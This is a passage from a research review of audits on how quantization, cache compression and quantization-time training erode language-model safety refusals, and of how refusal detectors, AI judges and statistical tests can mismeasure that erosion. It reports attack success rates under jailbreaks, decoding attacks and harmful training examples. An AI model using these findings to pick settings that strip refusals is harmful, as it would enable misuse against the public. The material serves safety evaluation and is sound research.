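### Audits with smaller or uneven losses

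Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They varied precision and temperature together, running nine models at three precisions (FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. A panel of six models judged the resulting replies, about 322,000 in total.

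The 4-bit builds had the same or a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the originals for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe of the original models, whose ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperatures made safety decisions much less stable in vulnerable models, even where the average ASR changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal also checked whether compression and temperature make each other's effects worse. Their index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the joint damage was mostly no greater than the sum of the separate effects.

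Prasad and Pal conclude that standard quantization is usually neutral for safety. That helps someone deciding whether to worry about quantization in general, but a claim that safety was retained is about one particular build. The finding that most other models were fine doesn't help a user of SmolLM3-3B, which was an exception.

Kharinaev and colleagues found that even the choice of the safest method depends on the model. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with four methods and measured the share of safe replies to OpenSafetyMini, their set of 1,067 difficult questions:

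| Method | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves some important values unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama was safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4 bits, so a lower bit count does not always mean a less safe model. A later version of the study covers 66 quantized variants and six methods, two of which involve training during quantization, and no method was best in every case. A developer therefore can't infer from a method's results on one model that it is safe for another.

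The measured loss of safety also depended on the choice of questions. To build OpenSafetyMini, the researchers asked GPT-4o to estimate how likely a model would be to refuse each question in XSafety, an older set. They kept the questions with an average estimate of at least 50% and then reviewed them by hand. AWQ lowered Llama's score by 0.6 points on XSafety but by 3.6 points on OpenSafetyMini. Someone who used only XSafety could reasonably have reported that AWQ preserved safety.

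A model's safety score can fall because more replies are incoherent, not only because more are unsafe. In human ratings of the 2-bit QuIP# build, the share of safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Nearly half of that drop came from replies that were gibberish or repeated text, which rose by 5.6 points, while unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points.

### When compression includes training

Some quantization methods adjust the model with training examples, which adds a second possible cause of damage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested three such methods, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. They used three sets of ten examples. One contained ordinary conversations, another paired harmless-looking instructions with replies that encourage compliance, and the last contained harmful requests with harmful answers. They then measured ASR on AdvBench.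 Before quantization, Llama's ASR was 0.3%. The table gives its ASR at 4 bits:

| Method | Ordinary examples | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

The harmful examples mostly show that harmful training data damages safety. The ordinary examples are more relevant to a developer with good intentions, and even those led to large losses in safety. At 8 bits, the three rates in that column were almost as high, at 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes a model very little, so training probably caused most of the damage. Training an uncompressed copy on the same examples would test this.

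AWQ involves no such training, so Chen and colleagues tested it with a decoding attack, which varies the temperature and other sampling settings to find those that weaken refusal. Llama's highest ASR at 4 bits was 42.4%. The uncompressed model's ASR under the same settings was 25.1%, so AWQ added 17.3 points. That 25.1% is the right baseline, rather than 0.3%, because the uncompressed model is also vulnerable to this attack. Across the six settings tested, AWQ added 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 for Gemma.

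The paper's own method, Q-resafe, repairs a model after quantization. It works as follows:

1. The researchers give each prompt to the original and quantized models and mark the original's reply as the preferred one.
2. They score each weight by its size times its effect on the model's prediction error, and select the highest-scoring weights as critical for safety.
3. They train the quantized model to favor the preferred replies, changing only the selected weights and repeating the selection from time to time.

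In one test on Llama, preference training on only the selected weights reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours. Training every weight took 2.1 hours and reduced it to 1.6%. Selecting weights therefore saves time, while the preference training seems to provide most of the safety. Supervised fine-tuning, a simpler form of training, left a QLoRA build with an ASR of 26.9%.

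The repair was less complete after quantization with harmful examples. In both cases, Llama's ASR was much lower than in the damaged builds but still more than 13 points above the original model's. This doesn't support the paper's broader claim that the method restores the original level of safety even under difficult conditions.

For AWQ, the researchers used no preference training. They kept the critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4, and Llama's attack success rate stayed within 1.3 points of the original's in all six settings. It is less clear how much memory this method saved. If they used the default of treating 60% of weights as critical, the model would average 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, losing much of the saving from compression.

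### Compressing the cache

A model can also lose refusals when its weights stay at full precision. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the stored keys and values instead, in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their main measure covers only the prompts that the original refused:

flip rate = (refusals that became compliance) / (all refusals by the original)

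In the 200-prompt example above, this would be 20/170, or 11.8%, if all 20 of the lost refusals became compliance.

On AdvBench, the flip rate with a 4-bit cache was 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.2% for Mistral-7B and 90.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma-2-9B largely kept its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of them at 2 bits. With differences this large, no single bit count would be a sensible safety limit for all models.

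Perplexity did not reliably show whether a model had stopped refusing. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so a perplexity check would have missed its loss of refusals. The same check would have flagged Llama at 3 bits, where perplexity rose to 31.0 but the flip rate was only 1.7%. Qwen's collapse was easy to spot because its perplexity had already increased by a factor of 1,803 at 6 bits. A model in that condition may produce a lot of nonsense, so its high flip rate may overstate how often it gave usable harmful answers.

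The Llama result shows why total refusals can be misleading. The original model refused 484 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, and about four of those refusals became compliance. If five of the other 36 prompts became refusals, the total would rise to 485, which would look like a slight improvement despite the four new failures. The flip rate ignores new refusals, so it can never show an improvement, and random changes can only raise it. An audit should report both the refusal rate and the flip rate.

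Builds with the same bit count can also differ in how many refusals they flip. In vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, one 8-bit cache format flipped 30.3% of Qwen's refusals and another flipped 7.1%, while the researchers' own simulation of a uniform 8-bit cache flipped 0.2%. The two vLLM formats use some of their bits to cover a wider range of values, which leaves fewer for precision. A developer who tests a simulated version may therefore miss a failure in the version that users get.

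Xu and colleagues prevented much of the damage, but the remedy depended on the model. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Mistral, rounding the values in smaller groups worked better, but the flip rate fell only from 15.2% to 7.3%.

### Why the audits disagree

Four of the audits tested AWQ at 4 bits, which makes their results easier to compare:

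| Audit | Model | Measure | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | llama3.2-1b | Refusal, by keywords | −61.8 |
| Kadadekar | mistral-7b | Refusal, by keywords | −15.9 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Safe replies | −1.7 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies | −3.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR under decoding attack | +4.5 to +17.3 |
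| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | ASR | +17.5 |

Some of the variation probably comes from differences between the models. The smallest model had the largest loss, and SmolLM3-3B was the least safe model in its audit before compression. If a model barely refuses a request, a small disturbance is enough to make it comply. But the models in the table also differ in their training, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

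The two Mistral results are closer to a fair comparison, yet one loss is about nine times the other. The studies used different prompts and scoring. Kadadekar's use of different software for the baseline could also explain part of the gap. Without tests of the same builds on the same prompts, there is no good way to tell how much each of these contributed.

Sampling settings can affect safety measurements even when the weights stay the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on Mistral-based ones. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the share of prompts with inconsistent decisions rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the four models tested, the compliance rate was lowest at 1.0,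 possibly because the replies had become less coherent. Two audits of the same build could therefore produce different results if they use different temperatures.

The number of bits also explains some of the disagreement. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which tested models with randomly altered prompts, found that 8-bit quantization maintained safety while 4-bit weights tended to reduce it. This fits the small changes in Kadadekar's 8-bit GGUF files, but it fits the Q-resafe results only if training rather than rounding caused most of the loss of safety at 8 bits.

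Refusal rates before and after a change can show that a build behaves differently on a given list of prompts, but they can identify the cause only if everything else stayed the same. A small difference does not establish that two models are equally safe. Kadadekar uses a practical tolerance of a few percentage points and recommends a formal equivalence test for anyone who needs to make a stronger claim.

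The evidence also comes mostly from small models with public weights. Apart from the cache study, the audits with detailed results here used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Kadadekar warns against applying the findings to models of 13 billion or more without new tests. The cache study suggests that size can help but does not guarantee safety. Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals at 4 bits, while the 7B model lost 15.2% of them, but Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 98.4% at 2 bits. Outside researchers usually can't make this comparison for commercial models with private weights, because they need both the original and the compressed version.

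## Human checks of refusal detectors and AI judges

The GPTQ build of llama3.2-1b lost 68 points of refusal when measured with a keyword detector, but 44 when measured with an AI judge. Comparing both tools with human labels is the only direct way to tell which figure is more accurate. Several groups have made such comparisons, and some of the reported effects turned out to be partly or wholly measurement error.

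### How a scoring tool can create an effect

Two numbers describe a refusal detector's accuracy. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of true refusals that it recognises. Its specificity, c, is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. If a model truly refuses a share π of the prompts, Abbas and colleagues give the measured refusal rate as

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

The first term counts the refusals that the detector catches, and the second counts its false alarms. With f for the full-precision original and q for the quantized build, the measured change is

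m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

The first part is the real change multiplied by s_f + c_f − 1. This factor lies between 0 and 1 for a detector that does better than chance, which is why a constant error can only shrink a real change. The other two parts are zero unless the detector's accuracy differs between the two models, in which case they can create a false change or reverse a real one. In these three invented cases, the specificity is always 95%:

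| Case | True refusal | Sensitivity | Measured refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error, real loss | 80% → 60% | 90% → 90% | 73% → 56% |
| Changed error, no real change | 80% → 80% | 90% → 80% | 73% → 65% |
| Changed error, real gain | 80% → 85% | 90% → 80% | 73% → 69% |

The second case produces a false loss of 8 points. In the third, a 5-point improvement looks like a 4-point loss.

Constant error in a refusal detector makes a loss of refusal look smaller than it is. This is less of a worry for researchers who want to show that an intervention does damage, but it is a serious problem for a claim that safety was retained. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared HarmBench's list of 31 refusal phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The list detected 53 of the 94 refusals (56.4%) and wrongly flagged four of the other 106 replies. A detector with those error rates on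 both models would show a real 10-point loss of refusal as a loss of about 5 points. SORRY-Bench's judge detected 92.6% of the refusals in the same replies.

Keyword detectors can also overcount refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a pattern-based detector labelled 50.0% of the replies as refusals, more than the human annotators did. Its patterns included policy references and warnings about misuse, which a model can easily add to a helpful answer. On XSTest, by contrast, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier. A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the replies, so a good result in one paper doesn't validate the same detector in another.

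### Small models at 4 bits

Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models from five families, all with fewer than two billion parameters. They ran each at 16, 8 and 4 bits on the 520 AdvBench requests. Their first detector searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". Two people then labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to AdvBench requests, without knowing which model or bit count had produced them.

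The detector recognised only 33.3% of the human-labelled refusals to AdvBench requests. This is lower than its sensitivity in normal use because the researchers deliberately included 20 replies of two kinds they knew it handled badly. One model family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which did not match the straight one in the phrase list. Other replies refused only after the first 200 characters, following a long preamble. Outside these two groups, the detector recognised 60.0% of refusals. Even a mismatch as trivial as the apostrophe can make a detector's accuracy differ between two models. If someone fine-tuned a model on text with curly apostrophes, this detector could report a collapse in refusals even though the model still refused as often as before.

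A corrected detector, which treats both apostrophes alike and reads the whole reply, recognised 80.0% of the refusals. The researchers did not rely on it alone. They estimated the true rates in three steps:

1. They sorted all 12,480 AdvBench replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether a small version of Llama Guard 3 found harm.
2. Within each group, they used the human labels to estimate how many replies were refusals and how many were harmful compliance.
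3. They weighted these estimates by the size of each group, separately for each bit count.

The results, averaged over the eight models, were:

| Measure | 16 bits | 4 bits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected keyword detector | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, human-calibrated | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, human-calibrated | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

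The corrected detector measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals. About 2.6 points of that drop were harmful compliance, 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor did harm, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed. Counting every lost refusal as a harmful answer would have overstated the damage by about 80%.

The direction of the effect is well supported, since WildGuard and the corrected detector agreed on it for all eight models. But the size of the effect varied widely around the average. The refusal rate measured by the corrected detector fell by 18.5 points for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.4 points for Llama-3.2-1B.

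The size of the effect is less certain. The second step pools human labels across bit counts, so it assumes that a reply in a given group is equally likely to be harmful at 16 bits and at 4. This is a milder version of the assumption that the study was designed to question. The estimated rise would vanish if the share of harmful replies within each group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16, and it would double if the share were 2.6 points higher. The estimated shift within groups, based on the labels, is 4.9 points, but its 95% confidence interval, −23.1 to 31.0, is too wide to show whether the assumption holds. The paper's much narrower interval for the rise itself, 1.7 to 3.5 points, depends on that assumption.

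The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators scored 0.380 on the four categories and 0.425 on whether a reply was a refusal. The final labels came from resolving their disagreements. The annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reached 0.81. Part of the difference is probably due to the replies. Very small models write muddled text, the replies stopped after 64 tokens, and the sample contained an unusually large share of replies on which the automated tools disagreed.

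### Soft refusals under cache compression

The clearest false alarm comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*. They gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after a safety instruction and 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. The model answered each request once with its full key-value cache and once with only 30% of the cache, keeping the first four tokens and the most recent part of the prompt.

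| Measure | Full cache | 30% of cache |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, keyword detector | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusal, HarmBench classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Refusal, judge based on Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

A person then read 56 replies on which the keyword detector and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. In 51 of them, the model had refused without using any of the expected phrases, which Chen and colleagues call a soft refusal. If the classifier is also right about the rest of the replies, the keyword detector's sensitivity fell from about 99% to about 81% while the true refusal rate hardly changed, much as in the second invented example above.

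The gap appeared only in some set-ups. It disappeared when there was no filler or when the compression method was SnapKV, which keeps the entries that receive the most attention. With 512 tokens of filler, the keyword rate fell by only 3.0 points, which could be chance. It fell by 1.5 points for a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B. For a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, however, it fell from 96.0% to 39.0% while the classifier's rate stayed at 100%.

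Compression lowered the keyword rate by 20.0 points even when the prompt had no safety instruction at the start, so the loss of that instruction cannot be the only cause of the drop. Protecting the first 64 tokens from compression, instead of the first four, raised the keyword rate from 80.5% to 87.5%, and protecting 128 brought no further gain. Early tokens therefore seem to influence how the model words a refusal, even when they contain no safety instruction.

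Some of the fall in keyword rates under compression is probably real. On 200 official HarmBench prompts, the keyword rate and the classifier's rate both fell by 4.5 points. In the human check, one person labelled most of the disputed replies, and nobody labelled the replies on which the detector and the classifier agreed, although both could be wrong on those.

### Incoherent replies

An intervention can also damage a model's ability to write sensible text, and judges designed for ordinary replies may then give meaningless labels. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes models fine-tuned on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Some of these models also answered harmful requests with a single character, and Llama Guard 3 labelled many of those answers unsafe. Another model, fine-tuned on true-or-false questions,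 replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and the judge labelled that unsafe too.

After training on ARC, the share of Qwen-3-8B's replies that Llama Guard flagged rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Across the copies of Qwen-3-4B, the share tended to rise with the perplexity of the replies. A one-letter reply such as "C" can't help anyone commit a crime, so at least part of such an increase is a loss of capability that the judge misclassifies as a loss of safety. A keyword detector would also count such a reply as a successful attack.

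The same error can make a defense look better than it is. With the safest SafeLoRA settings, the flagged share for Llama-3.1-8B after ARC training was 1.8%, compared with 6.5% for the most accurate model trained with ordinary LoRA. But SafeLoRA also made the Llama models' replies more coherent after this kind of training, so some of the measured gain in safety may be a gain in coherence. The paper recommends reporting the perplexity of the replies next to every safety score. This takes little work and would help readers notice when a judge's labels are suspect, though it would not correct the labels.

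Judges can also disagree about fluent text because they measure different things. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions, the share of responses that Llama Guard rated harmful often fell during training, while the share that SORRY-Bench's judge rated compliant rose. Both judges could be right, since a model can comply with a harmful request by giving safe, general information. A paper that reports only one of these rates could conclude that training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which it chose.

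### Judges under attack

Jailbreaks make judging harder because they often make a model produce strange or ambiguous text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four models to 100 HarmBench requests, some plain and others produced by four kinds of attack, including GCG and PAIR. It then tested four widely used judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

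People labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that make up most replies and that any judge should handle easily, so accuracy on all replies would be much higher than these figures. The finding still undermines attack success rates, because they depend on the replies that a judge flags, and the human labellers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) to be harmful.

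False alarms distort results most for attacks that try many times and count a single flagged reply as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. After 1,000 harmless replies, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Best-of-N, an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies to randomly altered versions of a request, looked like the strongest attack in one of the paper's comparisons but had the lowest success rate once the researchers corrected for false alarms. A modified model that produces odder text under attack could also appear easier to jailbreak, because the judge may wrongly flag more of its replies.

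### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Many papers use a second judge to support the first, as SafeMERGE did with ShieldGemma. Agreement between two judges is good evidence only if their mistakes are independent, but judges are often trained on similar data and can share weaknesses. For several of the HarmBench requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had mislabelled. If the judges' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

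Ma and colleagues counted a merged model's reply as harmful only when two judges agreed that it was. This rule removes false alarms that only one judge makes, but it keeps those that both make and misses any harmful reply that either judge overlooks. In the cache study, the human labels make the result convincing. The second judge adds little by itself because it followed HarmBench's approach to scoring.

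Disagreement between judges is more informative, because it shows that the choice of judge matters. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on about 5.3 million replies. StrongREJECT defines a successful attack more strictly, so it should report lower success rates. The gap between the two rates varied by up to 24 points, and the paper illustrates this with four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, the kind of related models that a retention test compares. Strictness alone should produce a similar gap for similar models, so the judges probably differ in other ways too.

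Beyer and colleagues also give an example in which human labels changed the conclusion. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 87.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 78.9%, a highly significant difference. Human reviewers rated them safe on 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by much more.

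### What 100 human labels can fix

Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defense check about 100 outputs by hand, which is a sensible minimum. Reading 100 replies takes a few hours at most and would reveal problems such as curly apostrophes, a model that answers everything with one letter, or polite refusals that don't include "sorry". It also gives a rough estimate of how accurate the refusal detector or AI judge is.

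It is tempting to use the same labels to correct the measured rates. Rearranging the formula for m gives

π = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and show how to calculate a confidence interval for it. In the second invented case, the build's measured refusal rate was 65%. Correcting it with the build's own sensitivity of 80% gives 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%, which is the true rate. Correcting it with the original's sensitivity of 90% gives 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%. This increases the false loss from 8 points to 9, yet the result looks more trustworthy because it has been corrected.

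Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger errors of this kind when judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. In mathematics, where the models were almost exactly equal, the raw labels showed a 4.6-point difference that looked statistically significant. The mathematics result is more worrying for retention claims, which are also about differences close to zero. These were tests of knowledge with two unrelated models, so the errors may be smaller when a judge compares a model with its own compressed copy, but Fiedler makes a strong case against assuming so without labelling replies from each model.

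A sample of 100 labeled replies is too small to show reliably whether a detector's sensitivity differs between two models. Suppose people label 50 replies from each model, 40 of each 50 are true refusals, and the detector's sensitivity is 90% on one model and 80% on the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity would extend about 15 points either way, so the labels could easily miss the 10-point drop that created the false loss. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for one model, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity can require about 200 labels to produce an interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited test prompts. With 200 labels for each of two models, the interval for the difference between them would extend about 7 points either way, which is too wide to establish that a loss is below 3 points.

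Researchers can learn more from the same labelling effort by choosing replies carefully. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) divided 185 human labels between English, Chinese and mixed-language replies and calculated the judge's agreement with the annotator for each group. The same design would work for replies from an original model and a modified build. The paper slightly overstates its evidence when it describes the judge as stable across the groups. Kappa for unsafe compliance was 0.92 in English and 0.81 in mixed-language replies, and groups of 55 to 75 replies are too small to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy.

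Abbas and colleagues suggest hand-labelling the prompts whose outcome changes. In the 200-prompt example from the previous section, the automated label changed on 30 prompts, so people could check every apparent gain and loss by reading only 60 replies, two for each prompt. This would miss cases where the tool gave both models the same label and was wrong about one of them, so annotators should also label a random sample of the other 170 prompts. They should not know which model wrote each reply. They also need clear written rules for borderline cases, because collecting more labels will not settle whether a rambling reply is a refusal if two careful people cannot agree on it.

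## Separating a real change from noise

Even when every response is labeled correctly, a difference between two refusal rates may be due to chance. Paired tests show how much of a measured shift could be due to chance. Showing that safety was retained also requires an equivalence test, which checks whether any remaining difference is small enough to ignore.

### Counting only the labels that changed

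Suppose an original model and a changed build answer the same 400 harmful prompts:

| | Changed build refuses | Changed build does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 320 | 20 |
| **Original does not refuse** | 20 | 40 |

Each model refuses 340 of the 400 prompts (85%), so the net shift is zero, but the churn is 10% because 40 labels changed. McNemar's test uses only those 40 labels, since the other 360 give no information about which model refuses more. If the intervention had no net effect, each changed label would be equally likely to be a lost refusal or a gained one. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Here 20 refusals were lost and 20 were gained, so there is no sign of a net shift.

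In the earlier 200-prompt example, the changed build lost 20 refusals and gained 10. Thirty flips of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, 9.9% of the time, so the 5-point loss is not significant at the usual 5% level. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend counting only the splits that favor the original, because a developer mainly wants to detect damage. Counted that way, the probability is 4.9%, which is just significant. Because the two tests disagree here, researchers should choose one before they see the data.

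Kübler and colleagues also show that, when there is no true shift, the uncertainty of the measured shift depends only on the churn and the number of prompts, n:

standard error = √(churn / n)

For the table above, this is √(0.10 / 400), or 1.6 points. A researcher who treated the two refusal rates as separate samples would get 2.5 points and would need about two and a half times as many prompts for the same precision. The paired calculation needs only the label for each prompt, which an evaluation already produces.

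### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A test can fail to find a difference because the models are equally safe or because the test was too small. Suppose the changed model answers 100 prompts, losing five of the original's refusals and gaining five new ones. McNemar's test finds no significant difference. But the standard error of the shift in refusal rate is 3.2 percentage points, so the 90% confidence interval is about ±5.2 points (1.645 standard errors each way), which is compatible with a real loss of 5 points. With 400 prompts and the same proportions of lost and gained refusals, the interval shrinks to about ±2.6 points.

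An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that any change is small. The researcher fixes a margin, such as 5 points, and then runs two tests. One must rule out a loss of 5 points or more, and the other a gain of 5 points or more. If each has a 5% error rate, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin. With 100 prompts and 10% churn, that interval is too wide for the changed model to pass, even if the measured shift is zero.

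| Churn | 90% interval with 100 prompts | 90% interval with 400 prompts | Prompts needed for a ±5-point margin | Prompts needed for a ±2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±3.7 | ±1.8 | 172 | 1,071 |
| 10% | ±5.2 | ±2.6 | 343 | 2,141 |
| 20% | ±7.4 | ±3.7 | 686 | 4,282 |

The intervals assume a measured shift of zero. The last two columns give an unchanged build an 80% chance of passing, and come from the formula

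n = churn × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would reduce the 343 prompts to 248. That many prompts is enough if the only goal is to rule out a loss. But an equivalence test can fail in either direction, so with 248 prompts an unchanged build would pass only about 60% of the time.

A build with a small real loss needs even more prompts to pass reliably. With 400 prompts, 10% churn and a 5-point margin, an unchanged build passes about 87% of the time, but one that is truly 2 points worse passes about 60% of the time.

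A shift can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Using McNemar's test, it found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points.

A 10-point margin would be too generous for most safety claims, and even 5 points can be too many. If the original model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, a 5-point margin would allow a changed model that gives them to 7%. The margin should depend on the original model's rate and on how much extra harm the developer will accept.

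Developers seldom state a margin, at least for capability. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, taken from methods papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None gave a margin in advance, and none released the individual answers for the tasks the claim relied on. These claims are about capability, but a claim that safety survives a change has the same logical form.

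Singh also analysed 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals, again on capability tests. Among older community-made models, 69% of the comparisons were inconclusive, showing neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. The share was 78% for newer models from one vendor, although these had changed much less. For these inconclusive comparisons, a paper could accurately report "no significant difference" without having shown that the compressed model scored within 2 points of the original.

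### Churn with no shift

In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those some answers had changed. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and another 34 right that the original had got wrong.

Kübler and colleagues found churn even when the model itself had not changed. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 test questions, and again with different software, with fewer graphics processors, and on different hardware, none of which should change the answers in theory. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong, without a significant loss of accuracy. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and a tiny difference is enough to change a token when two candidates are almost equally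 likely.

Churn also doesn't show which changes do damage. One 8-bit version of the model changed 8.7% of the scores but did not change accuracy. Another, which ran the cache and attention calculations at 8 bits, changed a similar share, 9.0%, but lost 0.8 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

Two models can have the same refusal rate without being equally safe. If a modified model stops refusing 20 weapons requests and starts refusing 20 requests for song lyrics, its refusal rate stays the same while the possible harm increases. Researchers should look at which prompts only one of the models refused, particularly when there are many.

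These results are a good reason to include a null build, a copy of the model with a change that should not affect safety. If the null build's labels change on 10% of prompts, the same rate in the build under test is not evidence of damage.

### Two 4-bit builds that changed in opposite directions

Kaya combined all of these tools in a test of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, each with a 4-bit build and an 8-bit null build. Kaya fixed the main tests and an equivalence margin of 5 points before the relevant data came in, but kept the plan in a private repository, not a public registry.

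There were two kinds of test. In the forced start, 562 harmful requests each came with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written, and the model had to continue. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts that had played no part in developing the test, and it opened the reply itself. A 14-billion-parameter judge labelled the replies. The shifts below are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean more compliance:

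| Model | 8-bit churn, forced start | 8-bit shift, forced start | 4-bit shift, forced start | 4-bit shift, free start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

None of the 8-bit shifts was significant, but only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the originals exactly. Random variation in the software can't explain these differences, because when Kaya regenerated 100 replies each from the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, every token matched.

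Churn roughly doubled at 4 bits. For Llama in the forced start, 104 labels changed, split evenly between the two directions. The 90% interval was ±3.0 points, so the 4-bit Llama build passed the equivalence test by the judge's labels. For Qwen2.5-3B, 101 labels changed. In 68 cases only the 4-bit build continued with harmful content, and in 33 only the original did. A split this uneven would almost never occur if both directions were equally likely.

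Kaya then hand-labelled all the pairs on which the judge's two labels differed, plus 50 random pairs per model on which they agreed, without knowing which build had written each reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, the estimated shift rose to 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. It rose partly because replies stopped after 128 tokens. The judge tended to count only replies that already contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it.

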